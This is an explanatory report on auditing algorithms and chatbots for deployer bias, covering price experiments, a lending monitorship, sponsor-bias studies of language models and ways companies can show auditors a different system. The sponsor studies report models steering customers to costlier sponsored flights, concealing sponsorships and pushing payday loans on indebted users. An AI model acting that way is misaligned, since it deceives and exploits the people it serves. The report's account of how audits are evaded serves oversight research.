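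Instacart showed different prices to different people for 74 percent of the products. For these products, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. The totals for identical baskets varied by about 7 percent. Some shoppers also saw a bigger discount than others for the same final price. At one Safeway, a bottle of ketchup was $4.99 for everybody, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

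The audit found that Instacart experimented with prices, but not that it tailored them to individuals. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and a shopper's age, sex, race, income or use of Instacart, although they had not collected shopping histories in the Safeway tests. With 193 people they could have missed a small effect, but the result fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price groups at random and did not use personal data.

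Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7 percent of what Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. One family would pay that much more than another only if it always got the most expensive basket and the other always got the cheapest. If Instacart regularly reassigned people at random, much of the difference would even out.

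It is also unclear whether the tests raised prices on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8 percent of the volunteers, $4.31 for another 8 percent, $4.69 for 22 percent and $4.89 for 62 percent, an average of about $4.73. Instacart said that most customers saw the standard price, which for these crackers would be $4.89, so the test would have lowered the average price. If the standard price was $3.99, the test raised the average price by about 74 cents. To find out, an auditor would need prices from before the experiment or from customers outside it.

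Even a test that temporarily lowers prices can benefit the company, because the company learns how much customers will pay. Instacart advertised that its pricing software could raise a shop's sales by 1 to 3 percent. It also told potential clients that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment.

When the researchers questioned the companies, Instacart first said that retailers set and controlled their prices on its platform. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs. It also acknowledged testing how large this charge should be, which means the experiment at the Target stores was Instacart's own.

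Instacart ended all its price tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the findings made national news, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating by then. The company promised that families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would now see the same prices, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*. Repeating the September tests would be a cheap way to check whether it has kept that promise.

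### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Upstart uses machine learning to assess loan applicants for banks and investors, drawing on unusual information, including where an applicant studied. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that graduates of colleges with mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. The agreement let the monitor choose suitable tests after consulting both sides (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

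With access to Upstart's data, the monitor found no evidence that any single piece of information acted as a stand-in for race. It did find a disparity in approval rates, which it measured by dividing one group's rate by another's. If a lender approves 40 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. The monitor looked for a less discriminatory model whenever a ratio fell below 0.90, as Upstart's did for Black applicants.

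The monitor trained many alternative models. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of them with the existing model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
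| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either model would have increased its direct income. The lenders and investors would have borne the expected loss, and Upstart feared that they would take their money elsewhere. These profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which nobody could check for rejected applicants. The monitor found signs that the model overestimated how many people would default.

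The monitor considered Model 2 accurate enough, but not Model 4. It reasoned that the existing model's error is uncertain. As an invented example, suppose the existing model's error is 100 points, give or take 5, and an alternative's error is 3 points higher on every sample of borrowers. The monitor would accept the alternative, because 103 lies within the range that Upstart already tolerates. But Upstart would compare the two models on the same samples, find the alternative worse each time and reject it.

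Upstart's method is better at detecting a real difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters in practice. To find out, the monitor tested a simplified version of the model and a less discriminatory alternative on later loans. The alternative's error had been 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on loans from the original period, but was only 0.4 points higher on the later ones. This supports the monitor's view, though not conclusively, because some information from the later period was used to build the alternative.

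Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations by the time of the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), but not the monitor's standard for accuracy. Upstart argued that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor warned that a company will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if it insists that the new model be as accurate as the existing one, which was built for accuracy. The monitor also accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

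Upstart had replaced the model before the monitor finished analysing it, so the monitor could only recommend a method for future versions. Upstart said that its new technique could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this before the arrangement ended. The public reports omit many detailed results to protect Upstart's commercial secrets, so outsiders cannot judge how much fairness would have improved in return for the lost accuracy.

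## Testing chatbots and shopping assistants

Chatbots are easier to test than a lender's model because anyone can question them as often as they like. In most studies, researchers have told a model to favour a sponsor and recorded what it recommends. These experiments show how easily a company could bias a chatbot. To find out whether a company has biased its chatbot, an auditor has to question the product that the public uses, and few researchers have tried this.

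### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) described seven situations in which a chatbot's user and the company behind it want different things, and tested how 23 models behave in them. In the main experiment, each model played the booking assistant of a travel site that had sponsorship deals with three airlines. A customer wanted to fly to Mumbai, and details such as their occupation suggested how wealthy they were. The options were two flights with comparable schedules, one from a sponsor at $1,200 to $1,500 and one from another airline at $500 to $700. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer wealth and reasoning mode (whether the model reasoned step by step before answering).

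Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials. Most models recommended it less often to customers who seemed poor. Only eight recommended it to these customers more than half the time, and two, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in less than 30 percent of trials. These figures come from the paper's first version, which was published in April 2026 and revised in August.

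Newer models have since replaced the four best-known ones in the test: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their successors may not do better. Larger Claude and Gemini models treated users better than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse.

Wu and colleagues also varied the site's commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted an equation to the models' choices:

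log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β* × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + *γ* × commission rate × sponsored price

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here *α* is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, *β* is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and *γ* is the weight it gives to the site's income. The price difference is negative, so a positive *β* makes the recommendation less likely, especially for a poor customer.

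Most models had a strong general tendency to recommend the sponsor. Their recommendations also depended on how much money the customer had, but less consistently on the size of the commission. An auditor who checked only whether recommendations rise with the commission could miss the bias, because mentioning a sponsorship deal was enough to produce it. Models that nearly always recommend the sponsor also can't do so much more often when the commission is higher. Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the more expensive one 21 percent of the time on average.

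Two rewordings of the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference. Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest made many of them recommend the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore still test what a chatbot does, even if a leaked system prompt tells it to put customers first.

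### Undisclosed sponsors and harmful products

A chatbot can also help a sponsor when the customer has already chosen something else. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a specific flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Most models still mentioned the sponsored flight in most trials. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, on average 21 percent left out its price and 65 percent did not disclose the sponsorship.

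In two further experiments, the model had instructions to promote sponsors when necessary for the user's benefit. In one, the sponsors were study services, and the user wanted help with a maths problem that the model could solve itself. In the other, the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and the user was in serious financial trouble.

| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
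|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one | 93–97% | 18–43% | 3–34% | 0% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship | 35–38% | 81–84% | 65–74% | 100% |
| Solved the maths problem but also promoted a study service | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Suggested a payday lender | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

The first two rows cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, with reasoning switched on. The ranges span the results for poorer and richer customers. Claude 4.5 Opus never talked up the sponsored flight and almost never suggested a payday lender, yet it had the worst record on disclosure, so a model that passes one of these tests may fail another. The disclosure results may also look worse than they would on a real booking site, because the site could print a "sponsored" label beside the model's text.

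### A request that removes most of the effect

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in an average of 46.9 percent of trials, ranging from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. When the customer asked for a neutral comparison table first, the average fell to 1.0 percent. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0 percent to zero.

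Customers may avoid a chatbot's bias by asking it to compare products on price and quality, but an auditor who asks the same way may fail to detect that bias. Questions that real customers have asked are safer for an audit. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to audit ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search. It took 117 requests for product recommendations from published chat logs and submitted them unchanged, including spelling mistakes.

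A table helps someone choose between two flights, but Maier and colleagues see no similar remedy for harmful products. A person in debt may be better off with none of the loans on offer. The downloadable models promoted a payday lender in 95.8 percent of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

Those last figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan". A reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2 percent, but the true error rate could be nearly 10 percent even if a check of 30 replies found no errors.

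The researchers' first attempt at the replication had two errors that could mislead any auditor who uses a language model to label replies. First, the labelling model used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned no label, so the share of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7 percent, when the original study implied about 65 percent. Second, the labelling model processed the chatbot's private reasoning as well as its reply. Because that reasoning mentioned the sponsors, the model labelled the sponsorship as disclosed to the customer, and the rate of undisclosed sponsorship came out at 3 percent instead of roughly 96. The researchers found both errors only because their results disagreed with published ones. An auditor testing a new product has no published results to compare with, so checking labels by hand matters even more.

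### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, at first to logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI explains in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to advertisements. By the end of August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to company figures cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026).

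That month, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published an audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. They used 91 sock-puppet accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or about three advertisements per 100 conversations. Advertisements were most common when the user wanted a product recommendation, appearing in 10 to 14 percent of those sessions. The researchers found that the advertisements were clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers.

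Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. This sounds negligible, but it compounds. For two neighbourhoods whose incomes differ by $30,000, the odds differ by a factor of

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

If accounts from the poorer neighbourhood see an advertisement in 3 percent of conversations, accounts from the richer neighbourhood see an advertisement in about 1.7 percent. The published ratio has only two decimal places, so rounding alone could put the factor between the two rates at 0.47 to 0.64.

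The audit doesn't show that OpenAI meant to target poorer people. Advertisers may have aimed their campaigns at certain areas, or bid less for wealthier ones. The accounts' conversations may also have differed in ways that attracted different advertisements. Lurie and colleagues could not see the bids or the matching system, so they could not choose between these explanations. They found no significant link with race, but considered their sample too small to rule one out.

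OpenAI's advertising rules were also changing. In February it said that advertisements could not appear near sensitive topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by 12 August the company was allowing some health and finance advertisements, and had changed its rules four times since March. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by SE Ranking, which sells marketing software, found advertisements on 28.69 percent of its healthcare prompts. These may not have broken the rules in force when they appeared, so an auditor should save the company's current rules along with each advertisement.

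### Do the advertisements affect the answers?

OpenAI promises that advertisements are labelled and visually separate from answers, and that they do not influence what ChatGPT says. Outsiders can check the labels and the separation with screenshots, but these can't show whether an advertiser's payments made ChatGPT more likely to recommend the advertiser's products.

SE Ranking found that ChatGPT's answer did not cite the advertiser as a source in 96.37 percent of cases. This is mildly reassuring, but ChatGPT can recommend a product without citing its maker. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues classified 56.7 percent of the sites ChatGPT displayed as news or product-review sites. SE Ranking's figure would also be more informative if compared with how often ChatGPT cited the same companies before they advertised.

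*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product without access to its training data or fine-tuning. This is true of a single user reading a single answer, but an auditor with thousands of answers could detect a large bias by comparing recommendations before and after a company starts advertising.

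Suppose ChatGPT recommends a company's blender in 20 percent of relevant answers before its campaign and in 26 percent afterwards (the figures are invented). Over the same period, similar blenders from companies that don't advertise rise from 20 to 21 percent. The difference attributable to the campaign is

(26 − 20) − (21 − 20) = 5 percentage points.

Subtracting the change for other blenders removes the effect of any model update that helped all blenders equally. But the company may have launched a better blender at the same time as the campaign, and its favourable reviews could account for the 5 points. An auditor could avoid this problem by working with several small manufacturers and randomly choosing the months in which each one advertises.

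Comparing accounts with and without advertisements is simpler. Free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an auditor could ask the same questions from both types of Free account. Comparing Free with paid accounts would be less reliable, since the plans may use different models. A consistent difference between the Free accounts would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence in its favour, because if OpenAI had trained the model to prefer advertisers, both accounts would be affected.

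No such test has established that advertising changes ChatGPT's answers. If it does, auditors can't rely on users to notice. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot with no advertisements, one with labelled advertisements or one that included unlabelled advertisements in its answers. The researchers concluded that people probably wouldn't notice the unlabelled ones. Companies also have a reason not to label advertisements. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclosing that a product was advertised reduced people's trust in the chatbot, even though they had asked about that product.

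### Random answers, item order and famous brands

A chatbot can recommend different products each time someone asks the same question. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each service the same 117 questions three times. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared on average 18 percent of all the products they named, compared with 29 percent for Gemini and 42 percent for Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from those of AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted two spellings of a product's name as two products.

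Because of this randomness, auditors need many answers to detect a small bias. By the sample-size formula for comparing two groups, they would need about 1,090 independent answers per group to detect a rise from 20 to 25 percent in how often ChatGPT recommends a product. A screenshot of ChatGPT praising an advertiser's product is therefore almost no evidence of bias.

Chatbots also differ in how they recommend products. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79 percent of the answers that recommended products, Gemini in 7 percent and AI Overviews in 2 percent. An audit that records only which products appear would not distinguish an endorsement from a bare mention.

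*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that a product's position and promotional wording affect whether an AI agent picks it. Suppose an assistant choosing between two equal products picks the first one listed 60 percent of the time. If the shop's own product is always listed first, the assistant will seem to favour it. The auditor can correct for this by running each comparison in both orders, which brings the average to 50 percent. But if the shop decides the order, the order itself may be biased, and the auditor should test it separately.

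Models may also favour famous brands that pay nothing, because those brands appear more in the text the models learn from, often with more praise. Famous brands also tend to advertise more, so an auditor who finds that ChatGPT recommends advertisers more than other companies may only be seeing the effect of fame. In an experiment like the flight test, the auditor can solve this problem by choosing the sponsors at random. On a real service, the auditor can compare how often each brand is recommended before and after it starts advertising. In a test with supplied product descriptions, the auditor can swap the brand names and leave everything else the same.

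A company's interests can also affect which sources its chatbot uses. Of the AI Overviews that displayed sources, 30 percent included YouTube, which Google owns, and 35 percent included Reddit, which has a data agreement with Google. OpenAI also has an agreement with Reddit, but ChatGPT most often displayed the technology magazines TechRadar and Tom's Guide. YouTube carries many product reviews, so it may appear often for reasons unrelated to ownership.

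### Why a chatbot's explanation is weak evidence

A chatbot's explanation of why it recommended something is more generated text, and it may leave out what actually affected the choice. In the flight experiments, the researchers knew that the instructions mentioned sponsors, yet most replies that brought up the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. In Maier and colleagues' replication, some models referred to the sponsors in their private reasoning but not in the reply to the customer.

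The sources displayed with an answer have a similar limitation. In the version of ChatGPT's technology that OpenAI sells to software developers, web searches returned about 37 pages on average, and answers cited about three. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues caution that neither number shows which pages influenced the recommendation.

An auditor can instead infer a chatbot's reasons from its choices. To test a hotel assistant, the auditor could show it hundreds of pairs of invented hotels, randomly vary their price, guest rating, brand, position in the list and commission, and fit a regression to its choices. If the assistant's stated reason is the guest rating, but a higher commission changes its choice between equally rated hotels, its explanations are unreliable. This method works only if the assistant accepts invented hotels. With a live booking assistant, the auditor would have to use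 real hotels and would rarely know their commissions.

### Paid links from outside tools

Shopping assistants increasingly get products and prices from other companies' tools, many of which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. An assistant may then recommend a sponsored product even though the company that runs the assistant earns nothing from it.

Pouryousef and colleagues looked for advertising in these tools in November 2026. Of 101,363 servers they could open, 579 (0.57 percent) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements in response to test queries. The operators of the tools had inserted at least 54 percent of the advertisements themselves, mostly as links that earn them a commission. Only 9.3 percent of the advertisements had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9 percent of the links obscured their destination. When the researchers reworded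 a query to show that the user wanted to buy something, many tools returned different advertisements but did not disclose any more about them.

These figures count servers, so they do not show how many people encounter such links. One popular shopping tool could reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones. The study also examined only what the tools send to an assistant, and a well-designed assistant might ignore the paid items or label them itself.

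An auditor who finds an assistant steering people towards certain products should repeat the test with the assistant's outside tools disconnected, if the assistant allows this. If the preference disappears, it probably came from the tools. The auditor should then check whether the assistant's company receives a share of the commissions before calling the result deployer bias.

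## Checking that the auditor sees the system that users meet

An audit can be accurate and still mislead if the auditor tests a different system from the one users get. In the best-known precedent, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in 2015 of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and more careful laboratory work would not have exposed it.

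An online service can also show auditors something different from what users see without anyone intending it. A company may run its data interface for researchers on an older version of the system, or leave some users out of a dataset by mistake. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which the data that platforms shared did not reflect what users experienced.

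### A dataset with half the users missing

Facebook gave academics a very large dataset through a research consortium called Social Science One. The dataset counted views, clicks, shares and reactions for every web link that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. Facebook had said that the data covered all of its US users, but in September 2021 it disclosed that the American figures left out about half of them because it could not detect their political leaning, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

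Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Smith (2021) reports in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that researchers said they had lost months of work, and that one apparently suspected Facebook of undermining the research on purpose.

The corrected data count against that suspicion. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data, which lowered the share of clicks going to fake news from 10 to 7 percent. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was. The minimum of 100 shares, a known limit of the dataset, distorted the figure more. In a representative sample of browsing records, only 2.5 percent of clicks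 from Facebook went to fake news.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

Even complete data can come from an unusual period. Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), randomly chosen volunteers got a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the control group kept the usual algorithmic feed.

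People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platform, and their political polarisation did not change significantly. On Facebook they saw over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but almost half as much uncivil content, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, so a reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

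However, the 2023 paper did not report that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithmic feed around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect in the links dataset, which Facebook had last updated in 2022, and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election.

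A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the temporary changes had cut that number by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown

59 / 0.76 ≈ 78,

and the gap between the feeds would have been 22 percent instead of 41. The true correction is uncertain. The changes overlapped with only part of the experiment, and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. A surge in election falsehoods may also have hidden some of the changes' effect. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, describes a leaked congressional memo that covers 12 of the 63 changes. Meta had reversed several of those by early December.

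The researchers stood by their results, Jackson reports, and said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions and had no control over the paper's conclusions. The editor of *Science* saw no need for a correction but published an editorial to alert readers to the criticism. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two academics from the project, later rejected the charge that such research had let industry partners control how variables were coded.

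The criticism does not affect the random assignment, so the experiment is still a sound comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn. But it weakens any conclusion about Facebook's normal feed, which matters more to an auditor looking for deployer bias. Bagchi and colleagues did not, however, show that the result on polarisation would have been different in an ordinary month.

The same problem affects a July 2026 study from the project. For three months, the researchers removed posts by sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 volunteers, and found no change in beliefs. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that the emergency measures had already cleaned up the control group's feeds. The experiment therefore removed only about three of the 250 posts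 a Facebook user saw each day.

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a feed has changed. *Beyond the share button* (2026) estimated how many extra views each share brought to a link on Facebook, quarter by quarter. The estimate fell from about 71 in the second quarter of 2019 to about 46 in the third quarter of 2020, while views per click stayed fairly steady. The paper connects the fall with the break-glass measures, but the third quarter of 2020 ended before most of the reported measures began, so other changes probably contributed. An auditor can use this method to find roughly when a feed changed, but not what the company did to it.

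### Searches that the company can see

A company may also clean up whatever the auditor looks at. Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on its platforms. According to internal documents about scam advertisements in Japan, reported by Reuters (Carrier Management, 2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people used to find scams in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms. The stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta's spokesperson denied any attempt to mislead, according to Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators' view according to Reuters*.

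Comparing the library with what users saw would not have exposed this, because the deleted advertisements had disappeared from both. The results for the regulators' search terms no longer represented the rest of the platform. An auditor can check for this by keeping some terms in reserve. Suppose scams make up 1 percent of the results for terms the auditor uses every month, but 8 percent for similar terms nobody has used before. The low figure then probably reflects a clean-up of the results for the auditor's regular terms.

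Test accounts raise a similar problem. A company may recognise them and treat them differently, sometimes for good reasons such as keeping fake traffic out of its statistics. Auditors can check for this by comparing their test accounts with new accounts that volunteers open at home and use normally. Comparing them with volunteers' long-standing accounts isn't enough, because personalisation alone would make the results differ. If the same searches return far fewer of a shop's own products on the test accounts than on the volunteers' new accounts, special treatment is one possible explanation.

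### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. For each kind, the table gives a question about deployer bias that an auditor can answer with that access but not with the kind listed above it.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Inputs and outputs | Does a shopping assistant recommend the shop's charger more often than an identical rival? |
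| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some internal values as well, such as scores | Did a scam advertisement run because the classifier failed to recognise it, or because the threshold was too high? |
| Full internals ("white-box") | The whole model, including the ability to retrain it | Does a chatbot's model distinguish advertisers from other companies internally, even when its answers look neutral? |
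| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results and developers' explanations | Did the company reject a version that users preferred because it earned less? |

Reuters' test advertisements on Meta's platforms left open whether the fraud classifier was poor or the threshold was lenient. A low fraud score would have pointed to the classifier, and a high one to the threshold.

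For the third question, Casper and colleagues describe a comparable test of whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. The auditor trains a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. If a classifier could identify advertisers, the auditor would still have to check whether the distinction affects the model's recommendations, since the model may distinguish advertisers only because they are famous. These techniques are still imperfect.

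Documents alone can't show how a system behaves, so access to documents and staff is not simply a level above access to the full model. For the same reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for any informative audit. It adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only if the auditor's queries reach the same system as everyone else's. Similarly, an auditor with full access learns little about users' experience if the company hands over a model it no longer runs.

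Companies worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run tests remotely without being able to copy the model.

### When the company knows the questions

Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 invented applications, half from each of two groups, and fails the lender if the approval rates differ too much. Because the verdict depends only on those 400 answers, a lender that sees all the applications before answering can give answers that pass and still treat real customers differently. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves more generally that if the auditor's only source is an interface the company controls, no test can detect manipulated answers that meet the standard. The audit then establishes "the compliance of the interface,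 not the platform". An audit that compares a shop's own products with rivals' has the same weakness.

The manipulation can also be very small. Godinot and colleagues calculate that two changed answers out of 400 would hide a difference of one percentage point. An auditor who rechecked five answers at random would find at least one of them only about 2.5 percent of the time.

One response is to ask questions that leave the company little room to manipulate the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses and that the company will stick to the answers it has given. Each answer rules out some possible models, and the audit is manipulation-proof once all the remaining models have nearly the same amount of bias. This is feasible if a lender uses a single income threshold, because two applications with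 almost the same income but different outcomes show where the threshold is. But a large neural network is so flexible that 400 answers barely constrain its other decisions.

The auditor can also use knowledge that the company doesn't have. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) allows for the possibility that the auditor and users meet different models. An auditor who already knows what some of the answers should be can detect a discrepancy, as long as the company can't tell which ones.

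Godinot and colleagues hide the questions instead. Their method has three steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, and the company records its model's answer to every one.
2. The company commits to these answers with a digital fingerprint, so that it can't change them later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor retrieves a random subset through an encrypted process that does not reveal to the company which answers the auditor has read.

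For some of the retrieved cases, the auditor already knows what output the model gives ordinary users. In simulations with data on credit, criminal justice and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that hid half of its bias. The chance remained very small for the hate speech data, in which the smaller group made up 8 percent of cases.

The doubling may be optimistic. It arises because a company that doesn't know which answers count has to change extra ones to be fairly sure of passing, which the calculation takes to mean an 80 percent chance. A company that accepted worse odds would change fewer answers and be harder to catch. The method also requires a regulator that can make the company take part.

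### Comparing company data with users' records

These methods work much better if the auditor has some evidence that did not come from the company's audit interface. Users' own records can provide it. Suppose a shop gives an auditor a log of the search results it displayed, and randomly selected customers donate copies of pages they saw. If 2 percent of the customers' records disagree with the log, each one has a 98 percent chance of agreeing. The probability that a check of 150 records finds at least one mismatch is

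1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If the true rate of disagreement were 1 percent, the auditor would need 299 records for the same probability, and 598 if it were 0.5 percent. If all 150 records agree, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 2 percent of all records disagree. The mismatches could still be concentrated in the few searches where the shop sells its own brands, so the auditor should sample those searches separately.

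A single mismatch proves little, because clocks differ and browser extensions sometimes fail to record part of a page. If such harmless faults affect 1 percent of records, a sample of 150 has a 78 percent chance of containing at least one. The auditor should investigate each mismatch and check whether the log is wrong more often about the shop's products than about rivals'.

The calculation also depends on a random sample, which is hard to get from volunteers. For example, people keen on politics would have been a poor choice for checking Facebook's faulty dataset, because they were the users it included. Each person should supply only one record, because several records from the same person are not independent, as with searches by one test account.

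Users could not have looked themselves up in that dataset, because it contained only totals, with random noise added to protect privacy. To check such data, an auditor has to find another set of totals that should agree with it, as Giglietto did.

### Proving which model is running

Cryptography could in principle show whether users get the model that the auditor tested. The company would publish a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The auditor would test the model that matches this fingerprint. When users later query the system, the company would attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that the same model produced the answer. Anyone could check the proof without learning anything else about the model.

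Godinot and colleagues review early versions of this idea. Researchers have designed proofs that a company trained a decision tree fairly, a protocol for audits that keep both the model and the data secret, and certificates of fairness based on the cases a model receives in actual use. These methods typically need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of extra computing. The hidden-question method needs less computing because the company runs its model normally and encrypts only the retrieval of answers, which takes about an eighth of a second for a one-gigabyte database. But it does not prove which model produced the answers. Secure chips that attest to the software they run are another option, but auditors must then trust the chip's manufacturer.

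Even a perfect proof about the model would not cover the rest of the system. A shop could prove that the audited model had scored every product and then apply a rule that moves its own products up. The proof would have to cover that rule too, or, for a chatbot, the company's written instructions. A service that retrains its model every day would also need a new fingerprint each time, and the audit would apply only to the old model. For a large feed or chatbot, the more practical checks today are users' own records and inspections of the live system, such as the inspection Elon Musk has promised for X's published code.

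## Legal risks of auditing without permission

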